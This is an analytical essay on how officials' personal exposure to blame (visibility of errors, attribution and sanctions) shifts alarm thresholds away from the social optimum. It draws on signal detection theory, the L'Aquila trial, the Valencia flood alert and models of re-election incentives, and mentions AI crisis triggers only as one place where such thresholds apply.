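# How officials' personal blame costs move alarm thresholds away from society's optimum

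## What makes an alarm threshold too high or too low?

An alarm threshold is the probability of danger, or the strength of evidence, above which a decision-maker raises the alarm. Doctors, drug regulators and weather forecasters use such thresholds, whether or not they write them down. So will anyone who has to act on an AI crisis trigger, a condition agreed in advance that obliges someone to report, convene decision-makers, pause a system or declare an emergency over AI. Because evidence of danger is nearly always ambiguous, decision-makers can make two errors: a false alarm, when the danger was not real, and a missed warning (a miss), when a real danger drew a late alarm or none. Both errors harm society, and both harm the responsible official through reputation, career or legal exposure. But how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm may differ between the official and society. An official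 who weighs the personal harm may therefore set a threshold quite far from the one that would minimise society's losses.

Suppose a technician inspecting an aircraft wing for fatigue cracks sees an ultrasound image that suggests a crack but doesn't confirm one. The technician must either ground the aircraft or release it. If the wing is cracked, grounding the aircraft is a hit, and releasing it is a miss that puts the passengers' lives at risk. If the wing is sound, grounding the aircraft is a false alarm that takes it out of service needlessly, and releasing it is a correct silence.

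*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes a US Air Force test of this decision in the 1970s. Researchers took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them by ultrasound and 133 by eddy current, an electromagnetic method. Some technicians flagged almost none of the sound specimens and others flagged nearly all of them. The bases also differed in accuracy, from nearly perfect to barely better than guessing. A badly placed threshold and poor accuracy need different remedies, but a raw count of errors does not distinguish between them.

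### Better evidence and a different threshold

Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar and other electronic signals, separates the choice of threshold from the quality of the evidence. It treats the evidence in each case as a single number. Real dangers tend to produce higher numbers than unreal ones, but the two ranges overlap. In an example from Swets and colleagues, pressure readings run from 0 to 40 for healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 for eyes with glaucoma, so a reading of 25 could come from either. The threshold is a cutoff on this scale. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups in standard deviations, and when it is zero, the evidence does not help to tell the groups apart.

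*Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, by Scurich, John and Burns, reproduces a list of published d′ values that includes about 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 1.5 for forecasts of rain in Chicago and 2.0 for the standard blood test for prostate cancer. Values of 3 or more are rare.

If the evidence stays the same, a more lenient cutoff raises both the hit rate (the share of real dangers that set off an alarm) and the false-alarm rate (the share of unreal dangers that do so). The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots these two rates against each other for every cutoff. Swets and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who orders further tests whenever the probability of breast cancer exceeds 5%, and who catches 80% of cancers while alarming 20% of healthy women. With a 2% threshold, the radiologist catches 95% of cancers and alarms 50% of healthy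 women, but is no better at telling the two groups apart.

Better evidence raises the hit rate achievable at any given false-alarm rate. In one of the mammography studies that Swets and colleagues report, general radiologists received a checklist of image features and a computed probability of malignancy for each case. Their hit rate rose from 67% to 80%, while their false-alarm rate stayed at 20%. They could instead have kept the old hit rate and cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%. Changing the threshold without the better evidence could not have achieved either gain. Which gain to choose depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

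### The rule that minimises loss

C_F is the extra loss from raising an alarm when there is no danger, and C_M is the extra loss from staying silent when there is. Each is the difference between the loss with an alarm and the loss without one. The online essay *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off* gives the example of a building where setting off the sprinklers costs T and a fire that nobody puts out costs D. Sprinklers that save the building still soak it, so C_F is T and C_M is D − T. Even a terrible danger can have a small C_M if a warning would not help. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, make this point about diseases that have no effective treatment, because failing to diagnose them does little extra harm.

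Suppose the evidence puts the probability of danger at p. Alarming then carries an expected extra loss of (1 − p) × C_F, and silence one of p × C_M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when the second figure exceeds the first, which rearranges to:

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a miss is 9 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. At 99 times it is 1%.

Medicine has used similar threshold rules for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, derived two threshold probabilities because a doctor can withhold treatment, treat at once or order another test first. Officials can often gather more evidence before deciding, too. The single threshold applies once waiting for that evidence is no longer worthwhile or possible.

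The same rule can also be written in terms of the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds of danger before the evidence by this ratio to give the odds afterwards. The decision-maker should therefore alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds:

((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (C_F / C_M)

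The base rate is how often the danger is real among the situations under assessment, before anyone looks at the evidence. Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving the formula in 1954. The formula's value is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point, where the benefit of the last few extra hits exactly equals the harm from the extra false alarms.

A worked example in the National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* shows how much the best cutoff depends on the base rate. Early detection of a cancer gains half a year of life and a false positive loses a twentieth of a year, a ratio of 10 to 1. Where 10% of the population has the disease, the likelihood ratio must exceed 0.9 for a positive result, and the best cutoff catches 80% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 17%. Where 1% has it, the ratio must exceed 9.9, and the best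 cutoff catches 42% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The probability threshold is one in eleven in both populations, but reaching it takes stronger evidence where the disease is rarer.

A threshold that was once right can therefore become wrong even if nobody changes it. Swets and colleagues found this with early HIV tests. Manufacturers had chosen the cutoffs for screening donated blood, and the cutoffs stayed the same when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people in groups whose infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. With costs held constant, the best likelihood-ratio cutoff would fall from about 3,000 in the group with the lowest rate to nearly 1 in the group with the highest. *Removable Defects* (2026), which derives the same test for a system that must choose between acting and escalating, concludes that the threshold is "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant".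 As the stakes rise, the same detector needs a lower threshold, which produces more alarms.

### Whose costs?

The algebra does not determine whose losses C_F and C_M are. Kaivanto and Steel take as given Richard Rudner's 1953 argument, from the philosophy of science, that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so accepting one always involves a judgement about how serious a mistake would be. They then use signal detection theory to work out where the threshold should sit. Richard Jeffrey had objected to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept anything, since they can report a probability and leave the decision to others. This objection has limited force for alarms, because whoever receives the probability still needs a threshold for deciding whether to ground the aircraft.

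Kaivanto and Steel end by asking whether a given medical threshold reflects the costs of the patient, the practitioner, the hospital, the insurer or the national health system. Their own tuberculosis example takes its cost ratio from a 1971 study by Lee Lusted, who asked physicians to value correct and incorrect diagnoses. Those values included the physicians' self-esteem, their reputation with colleagues and patients, and their fee, as well as the value to the patient and to society, so a threshold based on that ratio partly reflects the physicians' own interests.

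To keep the two apart, call C_M/C_F the social cost ratio when it counts society's losses and the personal cost ratio when it counts what the decision-maker loses. The threshold gap is then:

gap = ln(social cost ratio / personal cost ratio)

A positive gap means that the official's threshold is too high and alarms come too rarely, while a negative gap means that it is too low and they come too often. The gap is zero if the official's losses from false alarms and missed events are in the same ratio as society's, however light or heavy the penalties are. Most officials presumably also care about society's losses to some degree, so their actual threshold lies somewhere between their personal optimum and society's, and the gap is the furthest it can be from society's optimum.

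The definition uses a logarithm to keep the algebra simple. Society's rule is to raise the alarm once the odds of danger exceed 1 divided by the social cost ratio, and the official's rule uses the personal cost ratio instead. The gap equals the distance between these two thresholds in log-odds. If the rules are written in terms of likelihood ratios, both contain a base-rate term, which cancels when the thresholds are compared, as long as the official and society hold the same beliefs about the danger.

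The effect on the cutoff itself depends on the shape of the evidence. In the standard textbook case both groups follow normal distributions with equal spread, with averages at 0 and d′. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio at evidence x is then d′ × x − d′²/2, and solving for the cutoff gives:

x = ln(required likelihood ratio)/d′ + d′/2

Kaivanto and Steel give an equivalent formula. Under their formula, the official's cutoff minus society's equals gap/d′, so the same distortion of incentives moves the cutoff further when the evidence is poor and d′ is small.

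### A worked example

Suppose that the danger is real in 2% of the situations an official assesses, and that d′ is 1.5, as for the Chicago rain forecasts. A miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm for society, but only 10 times as bad for the official. The official's cutoff is therefore ln(20)/1.5, or about 2.0, standard deviations above society's.

| | Society's optimum | Official's optimum |
|---|---|---|
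| Cost ratio | 200 | 10 |
| Probability threshold | 0.5% | 9.1% |
| Required likelihood ratio | 0.245 | 4.9 |
| Hit rate | 95% | 38% |
| False-alarm rate | 57% | 3.5% |
| Society's loss per 1,000 situations, in units of one false alarm | 746 | 2,520 |

Of every 1,000 situations, 20 are dangerous. The official's threshold misses about 12 of them, while society's threshold would miss one. Society's expected loss is 3.4 times as high under the official's threshold as under its own. Society would do better with an alarm that sounded every time, at a loss of 980.

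Yet the official looks good by most ordinary measures. The official makes 47 errors per 1,000 situations, compared with 564 at society's threshold, and 18% of the official's alarms are genuine, compared with 3%. An auditor who judged the record by counting mistakes would recommend leaving the threshold alone. The official would too, because the official's own expected losses would be 3.6 times as high at society's threshold.

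A false-alarm rate of 57% is optimal here, though it looks absurd, because the official should raise the alarm by default. Before any evidence arrives, silence has an expected loss of 0.02 × 200, or 4 false alarms, while an alarm has an expected loss of 0.98. The official then uses the evidence to identify cases in which silence is safe. At society's threshold, the official stays silent only when the evidence is at least four times as probable without the danger as with it, and many harmless situations do not produce evidence that strong.

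Kaivanto and Steel calculate a still higher false-alarm rate for tuberculosis. They use Lusted's ratio, under which a false positive costs one four-hundredth of what a correct diagnosis is worth, and a test with a d′ of 1. In Lusaka province, Zambia, where 0.87% of people had the disease, the best threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 78% and a hit rate of 96%. At the US prevalence of 0.05%, the best threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 1.6% and a hit rate of 14%. They apply the American cost ratio to Zambia only for comparison, so they are not recommending a 78% false-alarm rate for Lusaka's clinics.

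The model assigns the same cost to every false alarm, but in practice the five-hundredth may cost more than the first, because people stop listening or because nobody can follow them all up. Swets and colleagues note that cracks in aircraft wings are so rare that even fairly strict thresholds tend to produce an unworkable number of groundings. C_F should include these losses. If they made a false alarm five times as costly to society in the example, the social cost ratio would fall to 40, the best false-alarm rate to 19% and the best hit rate to 73%. The gap would shrink from 3.0 to 1.4. How far an official's threshold is off therefore depends a good deal on society's costs, which are no easier to estimate than the official's.

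### Wrong beliefs and weak evidence

An official with good incentives can also set a bad threshold. *When Should the Fire Alarm Go Off* concerns decision-makers who maximise expected value correctly but have the wrong inputs, such as a mistaken view of how likely the danger is. In the example above, an official who bore society's costs in full but put the base rate at 0.1% instead of 2% would understate the odds by a factor of 20. That official would choose the same cutoff as the self-protective one and miss the same 12 dangers. An observer could not tell the two officials apart from their decisions alone, although better information would correct only the mistaken official's threshold. Inferring cost ratios from officials' decisions therefore also requires establishing what they believed.

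Mistaken beliefs and mistaken incentives shift the cutoff in the same way, so the essay's results on beliefs also apply to incentives. With a d′ of 2, it computes the loss from misjudging the odds of danger by a factor of 20 in either direction. Underestimating the odds can be far worse than overestimating them, especially for unlikely and very harmful events. Similarly, in the example here, if the official's cost ratio were 20 times society's instead of a twentieth of it, society's loss would rise by only 30%, because constant alarms produce a loss of at most 980. But this asymmetry depends on false alarms doing little harm relative to misses. If the two ratios were swapped, so that society's was 10 and the official's was 200, the excess alarms would multiply society's loss by 3.6.

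The size of the gap between the official's threshold and society's does not depend on the base rate, but how much the gap matters does. Suppose the danger were real once in 100,000 situations, with the same cost ratios and the same evidence. Society's best threshold would then catch only about one real danger in 3,000, so an official who never raised the alarm would be acting almost optimally for society. Kaivanto and Steel stress that when the base rate is small enough, changes in error costs hardly affect the outcome. An official's bias towards silence does damage when the danger is likely or costly enough for society to want an alarm fairly often.

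Weak evidence is a separate problem, because it causes misses at any threshold worth using. Even at society's optimum in the example, about one real danger in 20 goes by without an alarm, so a single miss does not show much about the official's incentives. Better evidence helps even when those incentives are wrong, because it shrinks the shift in the cutoff and makes real dangers easier to tell from harmless cases. But better evidence can be hard to obtain. Doubling d′ from 1.5 to 3 would cut society's loss under the self-protective official from 2,520 to about 685, but few of the diagnostic systems in Scurich and colleagues' list come near a d′ of 3. Moving the threshold to society's optimum would cut the loss to 746 with the evidence the official already has.

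## What does an official personally lose from each error?

The worked example assumed that an official loses 10 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm. Estimating this ratio for a real official takes more than a list of penalties, because an official is penalized only if someone notices the error and blames that official for it.

The expected personal loss from an error is therefore the product of three factors:

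expected personal loss = v × a × s

Here v is the chance that the error becomes visible, a is the chance that people blame this official for a visible error, and s is the size of the sanction, which may be a loss of reputation, job, money or liberty.

Credit also counts. An official may earn praise for a hit, or for staying calm when there was nothing to fear, and an error forfeits that praise. Let h be the expected credit for a hit and q the expected credit for a correct silence, with M and F marking misses and false alarms. Then:

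personal cost ratio = (v_M × a_M × s_M + h) / (v_F × a_F × s_F + q)

One example that gives the ratio of 10 assumes that credit is negligible and every false alarm comes to light. The official takes the blame for 80% of false alarms, and the sanction is a reprimand, which counts as 1. Misses come to light 80% of the time, but the official takes the blame for only 20% of the visible ones because several people handled the evidence. The sanction for a miss is dismissal, which counts as 50. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 50 = 8 for a miss and 1 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for a false alarm.

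Because the threshold gap is a logarithm, the three factors' contributions add up to the example's gap of 3.0. Sanctions contribute 1.4, since dismissal is 50 times as bad as a reprimand, while society's corresponding ratio is 200. Blame contributes another 1.4, since it is four times as likely to reach the official after a false alarm as after a miss. Visibility contributes the remaining 0.2. Comparing only the penalties in the rulebook would therefore reveal less than half of the gap.

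### Which errors can people see?

Whether an error shows depends on what happens after the decision, and sometimes the decision itself destroys the evidence.

| Situation | What people see after an alarm | What people see after silence | Errors that show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuation before a hurricane | The storm strikes or turns away | The storm strikes or turns away | Both |
| Treatment of a suspected illness | The patient is well, whether or not the illness was real | The illness develops or does not | Misses only |
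| An alarm that prevents the harm | Nothing happens, whether or not the danger was real | The harm occurs or does not | Misses, while correct alarms can look false |
| Grounding an aircraft and opening up the wing | Mechanics find a crack or do not | A cracked wing may fly on for years | False alarms, and only some misses |

When all is well after an alarm, people explain that outcome differently depending on whether the response was treatment or prevention. A patient who recovers will often credit the doctor, so an unnecessary treatment can look like a cure. When a health agency stops an outbreak early, the public mostly notices the disruption and may conclude that there was never much danger. People could react the same way to a pause that prevented an AI accident.

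When correct alarms look false, h becomes negative. Suppose an official expects to lose 3 units from a miss and 2 from a false alarm, a ratio of 1.5. If half of the correct alarms look false and the official loses the same 2 units from each of those, h is −1 and the ratio falls to (3 − 1)/2, or 1. If all of them look false, it falls to 0.5. An official who would lose more from an apparent false alarm than from a miss would do best never to raise the alarm, however strong the evidence.

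Even when both kinds of error are visible, as in an evacuation, people see the outcome but not whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence at the time. An official whose threshold is exactly at society's optimum may therefore still be blamed for each error.

### Who takes the blame?

In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Weaver argued that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same kind. He expected politicians to respond to this negativity bias by keeping awkward questions off the agenda, finding scapegoats, passing the buck and joining whichever side is winning. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), he similarly argued that negative messages about opponents work because they attract more attention. An error is thus more likely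 to become visible if the official has opponents who gain from publicising it.

Christopher Hood extended the idea from politicians to officials and organisations in *The Blame Game* (2011). In his account, people blame someone when they believe both that the harm was avoidable and that this person was responsible for it. He divides the defences into disputing what happened, shifting responsibility to someone else, and choosing policies and procedures that attract little blame. Letting one's own exposure to blame influence an alarm threshold is an example of the third defence, and an official can do it without being dishonest or even aware of it.

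Responsibility for an alert is often spread across several people before anyone tries to shift blame. *Obstacles to timely emergency messaging for acute incidents* (Bernfeld, 2020) describes how an American city without its own access to the national alert system issues an alert at night. The commander at the scene calls a dispatcher, who consults a supervisor, who calls the city's emergency manager at home. The manager calls the county's dispatcher, who transfers the call to the county's emergency manager, who sends the alert to phones at step 14 of 15. If the alert comes too late, each of these six people can blame the others. Blame for a false alert probably falls on fewer of them, mainly whoever asked for it and whoever sent it.

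Deflecting blame does not always help an official, though. In survey experiments, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?* (Miller and Reeves, 2022) found that elected executives who accepted blame in a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it, mainly because people thought better of their leadership. This complicates Weaver's account, at least for popularity. But an official who faces prosecution has a strong reason to say as little as possible, whatever the effect on the polls.

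### Two false alarms

Shapira's *Cost of errors of omission and errors of commission in risk management* applies signal detection theory to officials' evacuation decisions. He expects local officials to respond to the forecast, the likely damage, and their own rewards and penalties for right and wrong decisions. His example is Hurricane Floyd, in September 1999. The US National Hurricane Center told the mayor of Miami that the storm was approaching but would turn north before it reached the city. When Floyd was 100 miles offshore, the mayor, who was in telephone contact with the centre's head, called a partial evacuation. The storm came closer, turned north and struck North Carolina.

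The mayor ordered the evacuation despite a forecast that the storm would miss, and the forecast was right. This costly false alarm left the mayor about as open to blame as a false alarm can leave an official, but Shapira reports no sanction. He thinks most rational people would have made the same decision. He adds that some of those who bear the cost of such alarms become very critical afterwards, and that some evacuations in western Florida led to demands for compensation.

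On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency officials mistakenly told residents that a ballistic missile was on its way, and Bernfeld recounts that they took 38 minutes to withdraw the message. Within three weeks, the employee who sent it had lost his job and the head of the agency had resigned. The whole state knew of the error within the hour, and the agency could trace it to one person, so the first two factors were close to their maximum. But the message was not based on any evidence of a missile, so the case is a poor guide to what happens to an official who weighs ambiguous evidence and turns out to be wrong.

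### The L'Aquila trial

Some misses have led to criminal trials. On 6 April 2009, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy. Small tremors had preceded it, and experts had met as the Major Risks Commission on 31 March to assess them. In 2012, Judge Marco Billi found seven men guilty of multiple manslaughter and bodily harm and sentenced each to six years in prison, IBTimes UK reported.

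According to ScienceAlert, Billi found that the defendants had failed in their legal duties by producing a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis of the risk. He expressly denied convicting them for failing to predict an earthquake, though people often describe the case that way. Physics World reports that, in his 943-page explanation of the verdict, he also faulted them for taking part uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso, then head of Italy's civil protection department.

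On 10 November 2014 an appeal court acquitted six of the seven. It upheld part of the case against Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, but reduced his sentence to two years. Science Media Centre's *Italy quake experts cleared of manslaughter* notes that the sentence was suspended and left him with no criminal record. On 20 November 2015 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, confirmed the six acquittals. It also upheld De Bernardinis's conviction, as Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) reports.

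The appeal treated De Bernardinis, who had spoken to the public, differently from the scientists who had advised him. He had played down the danger, and IFLScience reports evidence that some of the victims had planned to leave their homes but changed their minds after hearing him. That evidence linked particular deaths to his words, and prosecutors would have found such a link much harder to make if he had said nothing. An official in his position might conclude that it is safest to give neither a warning nor a reassurance, even though the public gains nothing from that silence.

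The six scientists were acquitted, but they had faced prison sentences for two years, and the proceedings lasted about five years in all. The factor s has to include such losses, which begin long before a final verdict and which an acquittal does not undo.

International scientific bodies said that the risk of litigation might deter scientists from advising governments or even from assessing seismic risk. If so, the trial would have reduced the evidence available to officials, in addition to any effect on their thresholds. Showing that the trial changed Italian warnings would require comparing how officials responded to similar tremors before and after the 2012 verdict. A few cautious evacuations after the trial would not be enough, because the earthquake itself also gave officials a reason to be more careful.

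### The late alert in Valencia

The Valencia floods show how political and legal sanctions can diverge. On 29 October 2024 a storm known in Spain as a dana flooded towns across the province and killed 234 people. The state weather agency had issued a red alert at 7:36 that morning, according to RTVE's *La jueza de la dana pide al Tribunal Superior de Justicia valenciano* (2026). The regional government's alert did not reach mobile phones until 8:11 that evening. Europa Press' *La alcaldesa de Benetússer afirma a la jueza de la dana* reports that the mayor of Benetússer told the investigating judge the water in her town was a metre and a half deep by then.

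Part of the argument that evening was about how drastic the alarm should be. Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) reports that officials discarded a first draft ordering people to stay indoors, and that the final text only advised them to avoid travel. During the discussion, the chief of staff of Carlos Mazón, the regional president, wrote to Salomé Pradas, the minister responsible for emergencies, to rule out confinement. He maintains that his comments were not binding orders. Ballester's *La causa de la dana estrecha el cerco sobre Mazón* (2026) reports that a senior emergency official, in testimony, attributed the delay to the debate over confinement and to replacing words that sounded too Catalan. If so, at least some of the delay came from reluctance to raise too strong an alarm. That reluctance could equally have come from concern for the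 public or for a career.

The political consequences came first. Pradas lost her post after the floods. On 9 November 2024 tens of thousands of people marched to demand that Mazón resign (Santalucia and Wilson, 2024, *Tens of thousands of Spaniards demand the resignation of Valencia leader*). He announced his resignation almost a year later, on 3 November 2025. He said in a televised address that he had become the focus of "criticism, noise, hatred, and tension" (translated in DW, 2025, *Spain regional chief resigns over Valencia flood response*).

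No court has yet held anyone criminally liable. As of December 2026 the investigation had two formal suspects, Pradas and her deputy for emergencies, Emilio Argüeso. Europa Press' *La Audiencia rechaza la petición de Pradas y Argüeso* describes the suspected offences as crimes of negligence. In October 2026 the judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, wrote that there were clear indications that the two could have prevented some of the deaths in La Torre, a district of the city, by doing their jobs. Ruiz Tobarra has extended the investigation by six months, to the end of April 2027. In November 2026 Pradas denied ordering a recording that someone later manipulated and leaked, and pointed to the president's office instead. Europa Press' *Pradas niega haber pedido la grabación del audio de la dana manipulado* quotes her complaint that everyone was using her as a scapegoat.

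Mazón's position depends on the second factor, whether the error was his. He kept his seat in the regional parliament, so only the region's high court can investigate him. In February 2026 Ruiz Tobarra asked it to do so, and Ara's *The Valencian High Court of Justice rejects charging Mazón now* (2026) lists the suspected offences as manslaughter, reckless injury and failure to assist a victim. She argued that the negligence ran in a chain from Argüeso to Pradas to Mazón, and that each superior could and should have supervised the level below, according to Levante-EMV's *La jueza de la dana de València pide investigar a Mazón* (2026).

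The high court refused unanimously on 16 March and confirmed its refusal on 27 April. Spanish law punishes manslaughter by omission only if the accused had a particular legal duty to prevent the harm, and El Cronista explains that the judges found Mazón had no such duty. Infobae adds that they saw no solid evidence that he was directly involved in the decision to send the alert. The public and the high court thus disagreed about who was to blame, so *a* should take a different value for each kind of sanction. For Mazón, it was high for losing the presidency and has so far been close to zero for prosecution.

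Pradas's role also became more visible as the case went on. She had said that the alert was a matter for technical staff. Footage from the emergency coordination centre stayed hidden for about ten months, until the broadcaster RTVE published a first recording in September 2025, in which she could be heard giving instructions about the text. Everyone knew on the night that the alert was late, but a court also needs to know who decided what and when, and that can take much longer to come out.

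### Officials who never made the news

Cases like these don't show how likely an official is to be punished. L'Aquila and Valencia became famous because hundreds of people died and prosecutors or judges took an interest. If a warning comes late but the river stays within its banks, there is no inquiry, and the official carries on as before. Suppose one late warning in 50 leads to someone losing their job. Almost all the late warnings reported in the international press could still be ones that ended in dismissals or trials.

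Well-known cases probably overstate how much worse a miss is for the official than a false alarm. A fatal miss leaves court records and news reports. The usual penalty for a false alarm may be losing favor with the mayor or missing a promotion, and neither leaves much of a record.

Interviews avoid some of this problem. In early 2019 Bernfeld interviewed 15 American emergency managers by telephone. Together they had about a century of experience and had sent thousands of alerts. They named several things that can follow an alert, including damage to their careers or reputations, public frustration, loss of trust, psychological harm from public criticism, and death threats. Bernfeld treats these as consequences managers have to weigh when deciding whether to send an alert.

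These answers show that some managers consider the personal cost of an alert, but not how large that cost is. Bernfeld recruited mainly through personal contacts, and his counts combine consequences that had happened with ones that might. The list also covers only what can follow an alert, which is half of the ratio. Managers in every interview mentioned the time needed to validate a threat as a cause of delay, but a manager can want confirmation purely for the public's sake. Bernfeld quotes a manager in an earlier study by League and colleagues who did not pass on every tornado warning because people become complacent after too many. That complacency is a cost to society, not to the manager. In the same study, 60% of the managers surveyed said that they always warned the public after the first official tornado warning, and 67% said that they would warn before an official warning came.

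Some officials also issue a partial alarm, which falls between a full alarm and silence. In the California wildfires of October 2017 and November 2018, local officials sent alerts to people who had signed up for them, but did not use the system that reaches every compatible phone. In four jurisdictions for which Bernfeld gives figures, only 9% to 17% of the population had signed up. A partial alarm lets an official say that a warning went out if the danger is real, and it causes less annoyance if the danger is not, so it can reduce what the official personally loses from either error. There may also be innocent explanations, since many of the managers Bernfeld interviewed complained of unfamiliar software and poor training.

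### Do voters reward a good warning?

For elected officials, much of the credit in h and q has to come from voters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American data on disasters, government spending and election returns. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage, and they conclude that this voting pattern leads governments to spend too little on it. Experience of disasters does not seem to change voters' attitudes, since people in fire-prone parts of northern California or on hurricane coasts are no more willing to support preparedness spending than people who face little risk.

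If voters treat warnings as they treat preparedness, h is close to zero and the personal cost ratio depends almost entirely on penalties. The reward for relief could lower the ratio further, because a politician who misses a danger can win back support by paying for repairs. Most officials who send alerts don't run for office, but the people who appoint and dismiss them often do.

The comparison with warnings is loose, however. Few voters ever see what preparedness money buys, and it is spent years before anyone needs it, whereas a warning reaches every household on the day and people remember whether it came in time. Voters may also punish a missed warning much more readily than they reward a good one, as Weaver's negativity bias would suggest, but spending data can't show whether they do. Voters in Valencia have not yet had the chance to do either at a regional election. The next one is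 in May 2027, according to Europa Press' *Asociación víctimas de la dana 29-O ven "sospechoso" el "blindaje" del PP* (2026). By then the late alert will be two and a half years old, and the president who answered for it will have been out of office for well over a year.

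## When do personal costs make officials raise the alarm too late?

An official who fails to warn of a disaster can lose a career or go to prison, but these penalties stop growing long before the death toll does. Once they reach their maximum, the personal cost ratio stays fixed while the social cost ratio keeps rising with the size of the disaster. Beyond a certain size, the official's alarm threshold is therefore higher than society's optimum.

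Let S be the worst sanction for a miss and c_F the official's personal loss from a false alarm, with C_M and C_F still standing for society's losses. The official's threshold is too high when the social cost ratio, C_M/C_F, exceeds the personal one, S/c_F. That happens when:

C_M > S × C_F / c_F

Suppose, using invented figures, that the worst sanction is 50 times as bad for the official as a false alarm, and that a false alarm costs society $20 million. The crossing point is 50 × $20 million = $1 billion. If any miss brings the full sanction, the official raises the alarm at a probability of 1 in 51, whatever the size of the danger.

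| Society's loss from a miss | Social cost ratio | Society's threshold | Official's threshold | Threshold gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 5 | 17% | 2% | −2.3 |
| $1 billion | 50 | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| $10 billion | 500 | 0.2% | 2% | 2.3 |

The same official is too quick to warn of a $100 million flood and too slow to warn of a $10 billion one. Small floods are more common, so a reviewer of the official's record would find mostly needless caution and might recommend a higher threshold.

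The crossing point moves if the official can escape blame. In the earlier example, the chances of blame cut a ratio from 50 to 10. The same chances would lower the crossing point to $200 million.

Excessive caution about small disasters also depends on officials losing their careers for missing one, which often doesn't happen. If the sanction instead grows in proportion to society's loss and reaches its maximum at $5 billion, the gap is 1.6 for every disaster smaller than that and wider for larger ones. This official therefore never raises the alarm too early.

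False alarms about bigger dangers may also cost society more, since evacuating a city is more expensive than evacuating a village. If a false alarm about the $10 billion flood cost $200 million, the social cost ratio would fall back to 50 and the gap would close. A cap on sanctions therefore does the most harm where a false alarm costs about the same however large the danger is.

### When re-election is all that matters

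For an elected official, the cap may be losing the next election. Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, modelled an official who cares only about re-election. The chance of a disaster during the official's term is either high or low, and the official receives a private signal about which it is. The signal is always right if the official is competent and unrelated to the truth if not. The official announces the risk as high or low and takes precautions to match. Voters then see whether disaster strikes and re-elect the official if their opinion of the official's competence has improved.

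Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of disaster is 20% if the risk is high and 2% if it is low. Voters consider high and low risk equally likely, and initially give the official a 50% chance of being competent. If no disaster follows, their estimate falls to 47% after a high-risk announcement and rises to 52% after a low-risk one. An official who sees a high-risk signal and trusts it can therefore expect an 80% chance of re-election after a false reassurance, but only a 20% chance after an honest warning.

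Voters who understood this would ignore the announcement. Economists call the result a babbling equilibrium, in which the official's words are unrelated to the signal and voters learn nothing from them. Benoît and Dubra prove that every equilibrium is of this kind when the term is a single period and the disaster is less likely than not even if the risk is high. But uninformative warnings are not necessarily rare. The prediction that officials take too few precautions comes from a version with naive voters, who assume that the official's precautions honestly reflect the signal. There, the official ignores a high-risk signal whenever the disaster is less likely than not, however much damage it would do.

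The damage doesn't affect the official's threshold because the official loses re-election after either a miss or a false alarm. The personal cost ratio is therefore 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a miss were 200 times as bad as a false alarm for society, the official's threshold would be 5.3 higher than society's in log-odds. If a disaster is more likely than not even when the risk is low, the official errs in the other direction and always announces a high risk.

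Longer terms give voters more time to find out whether a warning was right. If the signals are reliable enough, a long enough term makes honest announcements possible. But for rare disasters, the term would have to be impractically long. An official who fully trusts the signal will announce a high risk if at least one disaster is more likely than not before the election. With a four-year term, that requires an annual chance of about 16%. If the annual chance were 1%, the term would have to last 69 years.

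Benoît and Dubra apply the model to New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina in 2005. According to the historical record, the chance of a Category 5 hurricane was 2.4% over four years and 4.7% over eight. They describe the failure to strengthen the levees as a rational bet for the government, but say the potential damage made it a poor one in expected value.

The figures fit the model, but they do not show that re-election was the reason. Katrina had weakened to Category 3 by landfall, so the chance of a storm that could overwhelm the levees was higher than these figures imply, though it would have had to be more than ten times higher to reach 50% over eight years. A more serious difficulty is that the Army Corps of Engineers, whose engineers do not stand for election, designed the levees. Benoît and Dubra themselves cite a review in which the Corps found that it had designed them for a fairly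 weak hurricane and had not responded to warnings that this was inadequate.

Benoît and Dubra assume that officials care only about re-election, which they call an extreme assumption chosen to highlight the problem. They accept that an official's other public decisions may offset the problem if those decisions strongly influence voters. Miami's partial evacuation before Hurricane Floyd is also evidence against a strict version of the model, since the mayor presumably put the chance of a strike below one half.

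Suppose, then, that the official cares about society's losses as much as anyone does, but also about re-election. Let R be the value of re-election to the official, in units of society's loss from one false alarm. Either error costs the official R in addition to society's loss, so the ratio that determines the official's actual threshold is:

(social cost ratio + R) / (1 + R)

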